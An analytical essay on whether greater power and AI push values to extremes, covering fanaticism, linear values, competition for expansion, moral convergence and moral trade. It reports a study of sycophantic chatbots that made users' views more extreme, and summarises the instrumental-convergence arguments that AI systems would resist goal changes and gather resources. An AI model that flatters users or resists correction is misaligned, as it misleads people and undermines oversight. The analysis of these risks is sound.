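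A change of opinion may be a move towards the middle. On a scale where 0 and 100 are the extremes, a 15-point change makes a person more moderate if it takes them from 30 to 45, but more extreme if it takes them from 70 to 85. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, making them a little less one-sided. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth for at least two months.

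The clearest evidence that technology can make beliefs more extreme concerns AI that flatters its users. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them made their political attitudes more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect, but people preferred the one that agreed. A company that gives customers what they like may therefore harden their views without intending to.

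None of these experiments turned ordinary people into zealots, and trying to do so would be unethical. They are also poorly suited to detecting rare conversions. If a new medium drew one user in ten thousand into a violent movement, the average attitude would hardly change, but a country with 50 million users would have 5,000 recruits.

### Fanatics with power

The main concern of the essay on ideological fanaticism is that the beliefs people already hold may be dangerous enough. It describes fanatics by three traits that reinforce one another: they are absolutely certain of their doctrine, they divide humanity into good and evil, and they will use any amount of violence for the cause. All three traits come in degrees. Martin Luther King held radical views for his time but was not a fanatic, because he stayed open to evidence and rejected violence.

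The essayists listed the ten deadliest intentional mass killings since 1800 and judged that fanaticism was a major driver of eight, all but the First World War and King Leopold II's rule in the Congo. Even a list of ten is informative, because the largest atrocities account for most of the deaths. Of the 266 million people killed in the 116 events they counted with more than 100,000 deaths each, 181 million, or 68%, died in the ten worst. Among events with more than 500,000 deaths, they attributed 69% of deaths to fanatical actors and less than 3% to democracies.

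The essayists' choices affect the result. They split the Second World War into three entries. They left out famines they considered unintended, including the Great Leap Forward in China (about 30 million deaths) and famines in British India (25 to 30 million). They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. If they had adjusted for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have joined the list and reduced the eight to seven. The essayists say they are not historians and remain unsure of many classifications.

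A bigger difficulty is that readiness to use unlimited violence is part of what defines a fanatic, so a strong link between fanatics and mass violence is partly true by definition. A list of atrocities also leaves out any fanatics who held power and killed few people. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, avoided the circular definition by studying kinds of identity instead of fanaticism. He assumed that killers want territory and that a sense of "us" and "them" adds to this motive. In his data for 1800 to 2020, religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. His results support a role for ideas alongside the desire for territory.

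An aligned AI could serve a fanatic as readily as a tyrant, and the essayists warn that more sophisticated alignment might not prevent disaster. Some researchers hope that AI could serve the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought more carefully. The essayists imagine a theocratic leader in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed. He might wish to become more devout and regard any new evidence against his faith as a temptation. An AI that tried to give him what he most deeply wanted might change the world to fit his beliefs. Giving the AI fixed moral principles would not help if fanatics chose them.

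A survey by the essayists suggests how extreme some people's wishes may already be. They questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who passed their checks. They counted people who agreed that somebody should create a hell and who said, in separate answers, that at least 1% of people deserved extreme punishment and that the punishment should last forever. The share was 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Answers to such strange questions are unreliable, and the samples did not represent whole countries. But if even a few people meant what they said, only a lack of means now stops them from acting on it.

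Fanaticism can also hold back a regime's technology. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists, and the essayists attribute the failure of its nuclear programme partly to the rejection of "Jewish physics". But they add that fanatical regimes can still get technology by letting experts think freely in a few useful fields, as the Soviet Union did when it built nuclear weapons, or by stealing what others have invented.

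### Conquest without fanaticism, and killing by liberal states

One critic of the essay argues that the Mongols and the European colonisers killed enormous numbers of people because they were much stronger than their victims. The Mongols wanted an empire and did not consider their enemies evil. The critic compares ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without the rider. If the critic is right, technology does most harm when it makes one side much stronger than another, whatever that side believes.

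An essayist replied that American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 coincided with an unusually peaceful period, so the values of the stronger side must matter. The essay also cites scholars who think Genghis Khan believed heaven had granted him the right to rule the world. The critic answered that the early Mongol Empire was religiously tolerant, and that even a kind ruler's values can change, so it is safer to spread power widely. The two positions are compatible, because superior strength makes slaughter possible and the values of the strong affect whether they carry it out and when they stop. The Mongols usually had some use for people who surrendered, but under Nazi ideology Jews could not save themselves by surrendering.

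A sociologist from Indonesia raised the record of liberal states. In 1965 and 1966, an anti-communist campaign in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people. Western governments that claimed to defend freedom encouraged the killers and gave them intelligence. An essayist blamed fanatical anti-communism and said the democracies had betrayed their own principles. Another reader objected that communists excuse Stalin in much the same way.

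The essayist's better reply was that American officials had to hide what they were doing from Congress and the public, and journalists and historians could later expose it. A single ruling party that has abolished independent courts and newspapers faces no such exposure. This is a good reason to value those institutions, but they protected Americans much better than Indonesians. And if every brutal campaign by a liberal state counts as a lapse into fanaticism, no example could count against the essay's thesis.

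### How much technology adds

The Rwandan genocide shows how little advanced weaponry mass killing requires. In about a hundred days, killers armed largely with machetes and clubs murdered at least half a million people. Besides radio, they used state-issued identity cards that recorded ethnicity, which militias checked at roadblocks. The organisers made up for simple weapons with huge numbers of participants, many of them ordinary neighbours of the victims. Autonomous weapons could let a government kill on that scale with very few willing people.

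Older cases are harder to judge. Matthew White, who compiles death tolls, estimates that 37.5 million people were killed under Genghis Khan, or 9.5% of the world's population at the time. He puts the toll of the Second World War at 66 million, or 2.9%. By his figures, Genghis Khan's armies killed a larger share of humanity despite having far less advanced weapons. A reader commenting on *Not Very Cheering* (2011), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, considers all death tolls from before about 1800 guesswork, and mentions a city whose entire population the Mongols supposedly killed but which appears in records some fifteen years later as a major centre of trade.

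Judging by long-run rates of violence, better technology does not always mean more killing. Thomson and Halstead (2022) estimate that early farming societies suffered between 277 and 595 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people, and hunter-gatherers between 103 and 124. The rate for the twentieth century, including both world wars, was about 75. In rich democracies today, between 1 and 5 people per 100,000 die by homicide each year. The evidence for the early figures is thin, but the trend would hold unless they were far too high. States with modern tools have suppressed much feuding and raiding.

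Technology can make the worst possible outcome deadlier even as the average rate of violent death falls. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the thousands that exist have added nothing to that rate since. But an all-out nuclear war could kill more people in a day than the Rwandan genocide did in a hundred days.

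## Which value systems are pushed to extremes

The regimes and movements that have used technology to extend their reach mostly had aims far beyond their means, but many people want less. A farming community, for example, might want its own valley, clean water, its own schools and no interference from outsiders. If it already has all of these, a thousand times more power would not change the world it would choose. Whether the extremising claim applies to such a community depends on what it values, what it needs to protect those values, and who its neighbours are.

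### Linear and satiable values

Values are linear if twice the resources produce about twice the good, without limit. Total utilitarianism is linear because a second planet of happy people adds as much value as the first. A faith is linear if each new temple honours its god as much as the last. Values are satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them almost fully, as with the valley community's values.

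The difference is enormous at the scale of space. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. By that estimate, utilitarians who filled the Milky Way with an ideal society would have achieved one 20-billionth of what was possible. The valley community would have had everything it wanted before anyone set out to settle space.

Linear values also influence what people build. Because each parcel of resources adds separately to the total, the best plan is to find the arrangement that yields the most value per unit of resources and repeat it as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this arrangement could be anything from a planet that lasts for an epoch to a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Temple builders would likewise choose the design that honoured their god most for a given amount of stone, and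 build nothing else. The valley community has resources to spare, so it can keep a pretty but inefficient mill.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a satiable outlook on which things are about as good as they can get if I, my friends and my family live well and the future isn't terrible. This outlook is satiable largely because it requires good lives only for the speaker and the people close to them. Someone who wants every wild valley in the universe left alone has linear values, even though her wish for each valley is modest.

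Values that level off can also behave like linear ones if they count good anywhere in the universe, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out. Suppose the value of Z units of good is Z/(Z + 100), which never exceeds 1. If humans are alone, their first 100 units add 0.5 and the next 100 add only 0.17. But if distant aliens have already produced a million units, humanity's second 100 units add 99.98% as much as its first 100. People with these values would want to keep expanding almost as much as a utilitarian would.

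A value system that needs few good things may still be unable to tolerate a tiny share of bad ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a view that totals goods and bads separately and limits how much each can count. A single pleasant solar system is enough to bring the goods more than halfway to their limit, and the same is true of a dreadful one and the bads. If a happy civilisation surrounded every reachable star (roughly 10²², by MacAskill and Assadi's figure), but one star system's worth of it was bad, the future would lose more than half its possible value. People who held this view would have little reason to create more good things, but a strong reason to search every star system for suffering.

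### How wealth shifts spending towards ideals

Most people have both kinds of wish. A woman may want a comfortable house, which is a satiable wish, and also want as many people as possible to share her faith. Economists can represent such a mixture with a quasilinear utility function:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what she spends on personal goods and y is what she spends on her ideals. f levels off, because a tenth bathroom adds less than the first, while g rises in roughly a straight line.

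Suppose a person's utility is U = ln(1 + x) + 0.001y, where x is personal spending and y is spending on ideals. The next unit of personal spending adds about 1/(1 + x), which shrinks as x grows, while the next unit spent on ideals always adds 0.001. Personal spending adds more utility until x reaches 999, where the two are equal, and every further unit goes to ideals.

| Budget | Personal goods | Ideals | Share for ideals |
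|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 999 | 9,001 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 999,001 | 99.9% |

Caring less about the ideal only delays the change. If she cared 100 times less about her faith, she would spend none of a budget of 10,000 on it, but still about 90% of a budget of a million.

The example shows how the extremising claim could hold even for moderate people. Two neighbours with the same personal tastes but opposed ideals will buy nearly the same things if each has a budget of 1,000. With a million each, they will spend almost all of it on opposed projects, even though neither has changed their views.

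Some people draw a hopeful conclusion from this argument. If nearly everyone cares at least slightly about doing good, very rich descendants might devote nearly all their wealth to it. MacAskill and Assadi object that the desire that never levels off may be a selfish one. Some people might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps.

The wish may also be competitive. If many people want to be the richest, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all, even though any one of them would be satisfied by becoming the richest. People who sincerely spend their fortunes on doing good may be wrong about what is good, as the temple builders are if their god does not exist. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* offers what it calls a rough guess, without data, that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as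 in the whole population. Even if that is right, and one person in 1,000 is an altruist, 99% of people with linear preferences will not be altruists.

These objections weaken the hopeful conclusion much more than they weaken the claim that values are pushed to extremes. Wealth would still go toward whichever desire weakens most slowly as more is spent on it, and a desire for endless shrines to oneself would lead to a world as strange as any moral theory would.

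The extremising claim depends more on whether real ideals are linear. Suppose the woman's ideal levels off like her personal wishes, so that U = ln(1 + x) + 0.001 ln(1 + y). Her faith then gets about 0.1% of a million, and the share never rises above that however rich she becomes. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses hypothetical choices to estimate how quickly extra money loses its value to people. The decline was fastest in choices involving altruism. That is evidence against linear ideals, at least at the scale of ordinary household budgets. It is weaker evidence about fortunes, because a donor who has done enough for one family can move on to another.

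The behaviour of billionaires is also ambiguous. *Convergence and Compromise* puts their combined wealth at around $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. In a note to the collected essays, MacAskill adds that giving may be 20–50% of what billionaires spend, since they reinvest most of their income. Some may intend to give the money away later, and others may like owning it. If future technology lets the rich buy an extra thousand years of life, which they can't do today, their personal spending may take much longer to level off.

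### Value systems made of limits

Some value systems consist mostly of prohibitions. More power makes prohibitions easier to obey, so even the extreme form of such a system might be quite modest. For example, a ruler who refuses on principle to kill anyone can follow that principle fully without controlling galaxies.

The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rules side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint against killing forbids me to kill one innocent person even to prevent five other murders. Nozick contrasted this with the goal of minimizing the total number of rights violations. With unlimited power, someone who follows the constraint still only has to refrain from killing, while someone who pursues the goal has a reason to put cameras in every bedroom to prevent violations.

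A movement can shift from persuading people to coercing them. In the 1820s, American temperance campaigners asked people to sign a pledge to give up spirits. By 1920, their successors had won a nationwide ban on making and selling alcohol. The country repealed the ban in 1933, partly because so many people had evaded it. A government that could cheaply monitor every home would have had one less reason to repeal it.

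Whether a value system is pushed to extremes depends largely on whom its limits protect. A monk who fasts doesn't usually think that other people wrong anybody by eating lunch. Two vegetarians may eat identical meals, one to keep her own body pure and the other because she thinks slaughter wrongs the animals. Only the second has a reason to close slaughterhouses, whether they are next door or on another continent.

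Precaution means avoiding steps that risk irreversible harm, and it almost always protects other people. A town that refuses to experiment with dangerous viruses gains little safety if a laboratory in the next town leaks one. As technology lets more people run such experiments, a cautious person needs rules that bind more people. Keeping other star systems as a nature preserve is even more demanding, because a single ship that escapes could found settlements that send out more ships.

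Religious limits on technology can remain local. Amish congregations in North America decide which machines their own members may use, commonly refusing cars and mains electricity, and they don't campaign for anyone else to give them up. Such a congregation could reach its ideal and stop, much like the valley community, though it would still depend on its neighbours to leave it in peace. A church that believed all tractors offend God, wherever they are used, would have a worldwide goal.

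Liberal pluralism makes one rule universal and leaves everything else to choice. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes a "framework for utopia" in which people found whatever communities they like, strict or permissive, and anyone may leave. No community may force its ideal on others. Taken to the limit, the framework produces an enormous variety of ways of life, while every community must respect the right to leave.

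Enforcing that right takes more power than it may seem. A strict community could raise children who have no money and no idea that other places exist. Somebody outside would have to decide whether those children were free to leave, and perhaps send inspectors. If people could create digital minds on private computers, they could torture those minds unnoticed, so whoever enforces the framework would have to either search private computers or tolerate the torture. Liberals who care about anyone who might be trapped will want inspection, while those who care only about the freedom of people they know of will prefer privacy. Technology gives those who want inspection more to inspect and better ways to inspect it.

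### Different ends and similar means

Even the valley community may need more than its valley, because a mining company could want the land, an upstream town could dam the river, or a drought could last ten years. Money, allies, weapons and good information would help against nearly all of these threats.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro generalised the point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers prevented it. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), under the name "instrumental convergence". An agent can achieve little without surviving and having resources, so almost any goal gives it a reason to seek both. Both papers are about machines, but the reasoning also applies to governments and churches.

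A satiable goal gives only limited protection against this. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. It makes them, but it can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps building equipment to check. The valley community would be in the same position if it cared only about the probability of keeping its valley. If each doubling of its defences halves the yearly risk of losing the land, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, another doubling always helps a little.

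Real communities stop because they also want other things. In this example, the tenth doubling takes 512 times as many resources as the first and reduces the risk by about a thousandth of a percentage point, so most people would rather spend those resources on holidays. A huge arsenal might also frighten the neighbours into building their own, and an alliance or a court may provide the same safety with far fewer resources. The argument from convergent means is therefore strongest for an agent that has one overriding goal and can get resources easily. Automated labour would make resources easier for everyone to get, which weakens the main reason for stopping.

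Convergent means give groups a reason to seek more power, but they don't make the groups' ideals differ. Temple builders, utilitarians and a frightened valley would all begin with power stations, computers and ships. *Convergence and Compromise* lists knowledge and feats of engineering among the things almost any plan requires. The worlds these groups build diverge later, when the groups stop accumulating resources and start using them. Until then, their similarity is a source of conflict, since groups whose ideals could have coexisted may fight over the same coal, metals or sunlight.

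### Selection for expansion

A value system can also become more common without persuasion or conquest, when the group that holds it grows faster than others. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have a handful. The Amish grew from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 by the mid-2020s because they have large families and most of their children stay. Their growth suggests that selection does not always favour people who love technology or power.

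Saving works in a similar way. Forethought's researchers note that people who care as much about the distant future as about the present tend to consume less and invest more. Suppose a patient group starts with 1% of the world's wealth and grows it by 4% a year, while everyone else's grows by 1%. After 200 years the patient group owns 78%. The researchers also say that patient people could be selfish or fanatical as easily as generous. A permanent settlement reached within decades would cut this process short.

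The economist Robin Hanson worked out an extreme case in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He assumed that space colonists have varied values, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so the first ship to reach one takes it. If a colony launches N ships and one in A survives the journey, the colony founds N/A new colonies on average.

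If a colony launches 1,000 ships and one in ten survives, it founds 100 colonies. Descendants who set off sooner or fly faster could lose more ships, still increase in number, and pull ahead of the rest. Others could then overtake them by taking greater risks. The race stops only when 999 of a frontier colony's 1,000 ships fail. Long before then, colonists who want a pleasant life at each stop have fallen behind. In *The Great Filter*, an essay on why nobody has detected aliens, Hanson suggests that those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate will be outnumbered.

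The result depends on small differences accumulating over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replies that colonists might travel very long distances using limited resources. Settlement would then take few generations, and the pressure towards faster and more wasteful expansion might be much weaker. A civilisation that wanted happy lives could also claim star systems first and fill them with people later. It would fall only slightly behind rivals who cared only about speed, but it would have to make sure that its colonists still wanted those happy lives by then.

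Some astronomers have expected selection to work in the opposite direction. Hanson quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after they develop apocalyptic weapons, so the ones that last long enough to colonise the galaxy are the least inclined to conquer it. Nuclear weapons make this argument plausible, but it has to hold for nearly every state and individual in a civilisation, because one surviving expansionist group could outgrow all its peaceful neighbours.

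In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom feared that people who spend time on music, play and friendship might lose out to agents that spend all their effort on competing, and that the winners might not even be conscious. He thought only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could reliably prevent this. A singleton could be a democracy. It could tax the pure competitors and subsidise people who lead fuller lives, so that enjoying life would no longer put them at a disadvantage.

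Hanson (2003) agreed in a mailing list message that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. MacAskill and Assadi are more optimistic. They expect future people to understand these pressures and cooperate to stop them.

States could cooperate without one government running everything. They could agree on who owns which star systems and enforce those claims, in which case Hanson's assumption that the first ship wins would no longer hold. They could also ban settlement while they negotiated. Any such agreement would have to come early, because no police force could catch a ship that left a year ago at close to the speed of light. It would also need an authority able to stop every launch, and a group that captured that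 authority could use it to impose its own ideal.

### Which value systems each route reaches

Greater power can therefore affect a value system through the system's content, the means its followers need, or competition with other systems. The table applies these routes to the main examples.

| Value system | Content | Means | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Wants more without limit | Strong reason to gather resources first | Keeps up if happy lives can wait |
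| Faith that wants endless temples | Wants more without limit | Strong reason to gather resources first | Falls behind if every colony must build before it expands |
| Valley community | Has enough | Wants more only for safety | Others outnumber it and may displace it |
| Amish-style restraint | Has enough | Relies on peaceful neighbours | Depends on family size and how many children stay |
| Precaution about shared dangers | Wants rules that bind everyone | Needs the power to enforce them | Fails if one group ignores the rules |
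| Nozick's framework | Wants one rule and many ways of life | Needs the power to protect people who leave | Must restrain communities that expand into others |

The content of a value system can push it to extremes most directly, but this applies only to linear values and to limits that people want everyone to obey. Nobody knows what share of humanity holds such values, since few people have had to decide what they would do with a planet. The pursuit of means affects more value systems, but its pull is weaker because ordinary people get tired, want other things and trust their allies. Competition could affect everyone, including people who are already satisfied, but only over long periods without enforceable agreements. The valley community can keep its modest ideal under all three pressures, but people with larger ambitions will largely determine whether it stays in the valley.

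## Convergence, trade and shared power as moderating forces

The valley community will be safer if its ambitious neighbours come to want similar things, find a bargain that suits everyone, or live under institutions that stop any of them from acting alone. Any of these might lead people with very different ideals to a world they can all accept.

### Whether reflection brings people together

Many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because one of them expects frail patients to be pressured to die. Better evidence could settle this without changing either person's values. Forethought's researchers think advanced AI could resolve many such disagreements, and correct mistakes in reasoning that people recognise once someone points them out. It could also let people reflect for far longer than a human lifetime, by simulating how their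 views would develop from different starting points. Nick Bostrom compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If humans are that bad at philosophy, better thinkers might solve moral problems that now look hopeless.

History gives some support to this hope. Over the past few centuries, most countries have abolished slavery and given women the vote, and even most dictatorships now claim to be democracies.

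Forethought's researchers still think that widespread convergence is unlikely, because it would require most people with power to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and to want to act on it. Suppose a man gives money to a donkey sanctuary. If he would switch to another cause on learning that it did more good, he wants to do good *de dicto*, as philosophers put it, meaning that he wants whatever turns out to be best. If he would stick with donkeys regardless, he wants to do good only *de re*. The researchers suspect that most people are motivated in the second way and want more of the particular things they like, including their own power.

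Pressure may also explain much of the existing agreement. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People who depend on their neighbours for trade and safety have good reason to hold views their neighbours can tolerate. A group with enough machines and weapons to manage alone would have less reason to do so.

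The record of moral progress has several possible explanations too. People who grew up with modern values will tend to think history has moved in the right direction. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, and that advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Many oppressed groups also won their rights by protesting and striking. Chickens can't do either, and people slaughter about 200 million of them every day. Future engineers could design digital minds that never complain. Moral argument may also have contributed, since many British abolitionists campaigned for people they had never met, but the other explanations make it risky to assume that progress will continue on every issue.

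Forethought's researchers compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after 10 metres, whichever directions they take, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles after 100 miles. The comparison assumes nothing draws the walkers to the same destination. Mathematicians in different countries often reach the same theorem because the same proofs convince them, and moral arguments might sometimes lead people to agree the same way.

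### People who learn what is right and do not care

If moral realism is true, there is a correct moral view for people to converge on, but it might strike most of them as strange, and they might not want to follow it. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral belief always brings some motivation to act on it. Externalists think it need not. If they are right, a whole society could learn the truth about ethics and carry on as before. Forethought's researchers give the example of people who come to believe they should give to charity and still don't.

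Internalists think that sincere moral beliefs motivate people to act. If so, people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to find out what morality requires, much as someone might avoid a friend who lectures about charity. AI advisers could make this avoidance easier. Politicians usually appoint advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. Someone could likewise tell an AI to reflect on ethics but never question a particular scripture.

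People may also reject conclusions they expect they would reach with more thought. Forethought's researchers imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner. The buyer might suspect that, after countless years of thought, they would no longer see why their partner's interests should count for more than a stranger's. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. Explaining the argument might not help if following it takes far more time or intelligence than the listener has. The researchers compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

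If subjectivism is true, people are more likely to care about the conclusions they reach, because those conclusions come from their own attitudes. But different people then have less reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who become classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also have to choose how to reflect, such as how much weight to give a strong gut feeling when it conflicts with a simple theory.

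This argument is strongest against the hope of a "mostly great" future, which is a very demanding standard. People need much less agreement to find one another's worlds acceptable. Reflection could help by removing the beliefs that make other people's ideals seem worthless. But it could also make acceptance harder. Forethought's researchers think it may lead more people to adopt linear values, which no share of the universe fully satisfies.

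### What surveys show about changing values

Many societies have become richer, better educated and more connected within a single lifetime, so researchers can check whether their values have converged. Karl Marx and later modernisation theorists expected economic development to transform cultures everywhere. Others, including Max Weber, thought that cultural traditions had a lasting influence of their own. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, tested these ideas with three waves of the World Values Survey, in which interviewers asked people similar questions in 65 societies with three-quarters of the world's population.

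Both sides were partly right. Economic development went along with a shift from absolute rules towards more rational, tolerant, trusting and participatory values. But a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist heritage continued to influence values as societies modernised. Members of different religions within one country differed much less than people in different countries did. Inglehart and Baker concluded that schools and mass media pass on a national culture.

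Societies can move in the same direction without getting closer, and on some questions they have moved further apart. Between 1981 and 2022, the World Values Survey covered 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part at least twice. Countries' average answers became more spread out on 27 of the 40 values questions that appeared in all seven waves. The overall trend was modest, but the spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children.

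Australia and Pakistan show how such gaps open up. Divorce scores run from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

| Country | Obedience important, first survey | Obedience important, latest survey | Divorce, first survey | Divorce, latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 39% | 18% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Pakistan | 32% | 49% | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The two countries moved in opposite directions on obedience but in the same direction on divorce, where Australia moved much further. On the seven questions with the greatest divergence, average support for personal freedom rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but hardly changed in Asia and Africa.

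Countries with similar incomes have held similar values throughout the period, and the values of rich countries have become the most unusual by world standards. Yet the values of Canada and Hong Kong moved apart even though income per person in both rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On the same scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Within Europe, richer countries have more distinctive values, but the surveys show no clear link between wealth and distinctiveness within Asia or Africa. Geographic closeness has become a better predictor of similar values, so some regions have converged even as the world has diverged.

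The divergence may not last. Among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but did not clearly change after that. The gap could close if Asian and African countries later follow the path Western countries took. Forty years of data is not enough to tell whether the split is lasting or those countries are changing in the same way but much later.

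Survey answers are weak evidence of people's views on extreme futures. Interviewers asked about divorce and obedience, not about whether to fill a galaxy with digital minds. People who agree about ordinary medicine can still disagree about permanent bliss, as the brother and sister did, and an Australian and a Pakistani who disagree about divorce might be equally horrified by a planet of rats on heroin. The answers also mix people's values with their factual beliefs and their sense of what is respectable to say. They show how opinions change as countries grow richer, not how they would change after long and careful thought. A national average is also a poor guide to the views of the few people who might control the most powerful AI.

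### Trade between people with different morals

People who never agree can still make bargains. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In the paper's first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more valuable.

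Direct opponents can trade as well. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since their gifts would largely cancel out, they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, a charity they both support. The trade can still appeal to both of them if they are somewhat overconfident about their own campaigns. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each will expect the two campaign gifts together to help their side as much as a single $500 gift to their own campaign. They should still prefer Oxfam if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own campaign.

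The same idea applies to dividing resources. Suppose two groups share 100 units of resources, 10 of them near home and 90 far away. Group A doesn't care about location and values every unit at 1. Group B is attached to home and values each near unit at 10 and each far unit at 0.1.

| Division | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets 5 near and 45 far units | 50 | 54.5 |
| B gets the near units, A gets the far units | 90 | 100 |
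| A gets everything | 100 | 0 |
| B gets everything | 0 | 109 |

If the groups start with an equal split and B trades its far units for A's near ones, both do much better. Each ends up with at least 90% of what it would get by owning everything, without changing its values. Forethought's researchers imagine a similar deal in which people with common-sense ideals keep the Milky Way and total utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies.

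A deal has to improve on what would happen without one, and often several deals do. Ord leaves the choice among them to bargaining theory. A standard rule, Nash bargaining, selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. If B takes the near units and A the far ones, A gains 40 and B gains 45.5 compared with the equal split, and no other division of the 100 units gives a larger product.

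These gains exist because the groups want different things. If B also valued every unit at 1, one group could get more only if the other got less. Forethought's researchers point out that people with similar values may therefore have less to trade. Two believers who each want as much worship as possible for their own god will compete for the same temples. Either of them could probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist, who wants different things from the land.

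Two groups that want the same resources might still find a use that suits both. A hedonist and someone who cares mainly about wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise. If they had 100 units of resources and each thought this use was 90% as good as their own ideal, each would get the equivalent of 90 units, compared with 50 if they split the resources evenly. Such hybrids are less promising when both sides have linear values and very specific ideals, since a computer that produces the most bliss per gram may have no room for wisdom.

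Forethought's researchers think trade and compromise are the most likely route to a mostly great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify. MacAskill's personal estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, was once below 1% of what it could be. He raised it to nearly 10% after considering arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis.

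### Keeping the bargain

Moral trade is rare today, partly because the parties find it hard to check that the other side is keeping the deal. Victoria, for example, can't watch everything Paul eats. Ord suggests that people could inspect receipts, end the deal if the other side cheats, or deposit money that they lose if they break their word. People with strict rules against lying and breaking promises may be especially good trading partners, because a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might think it right to break a promise if nobody could enforce it and no reputation was at stake.

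Victoria also has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. A contract can't settle that, and Paul himself may not know. A greengrocer's customers don't have this problem, because they can be fairly sure that the greengrocer wouldn't have given the vegetables away. Ord thinks these doubts are one reason moral trade will probably never bring gains as large as ordinary trade does.

American voters have shown that strangers can trade over moral and political questions. In the presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites paired voters in different states so that a Ralph Nader supporter in a closely fought state could vote for the Democrat while a Democrat in a safe state voted for Nader. Some sites closed for fear of prosecution before a federal appeals court ruled such exchanges legal. In 2012 another site, Repledge, was set up to match donations to the two main parties and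 send the matched money to charity instead. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission for legal advice, but the commission split three to three, and the site closed before any trades took place.

Forethought's researchers expect AI to remove many of these obstacles. AI delegates could search constantly for good deals, and superintelligence might make contracts that nobody could break. Such contracts would prevent cheating, but they would help less with establishing what Paul would have done anyway, because anyone who hopes to be paid for being vegetarian has a reason to exaggerate how much they like meat.

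A deal that satisfies both parties can also harm outsiders. Groups A and B might divide the near and far units between them without asking the valley community, which lives on one of the near ones. Ord argues that moral trade is unlikely to do harm overall if people of all moral views take part. That condition is hard to meet when some of the people affected are poor or haven't been born yet.

### Institutions that force compromise

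Some groups would rather win than bargain, but political institutions can make it impossible for them to win alone. Ord gives the example of an independent senator who holds the balance of power. The senator supports several of the government's bills, and in return the government adopts the policy the senator cares about most.

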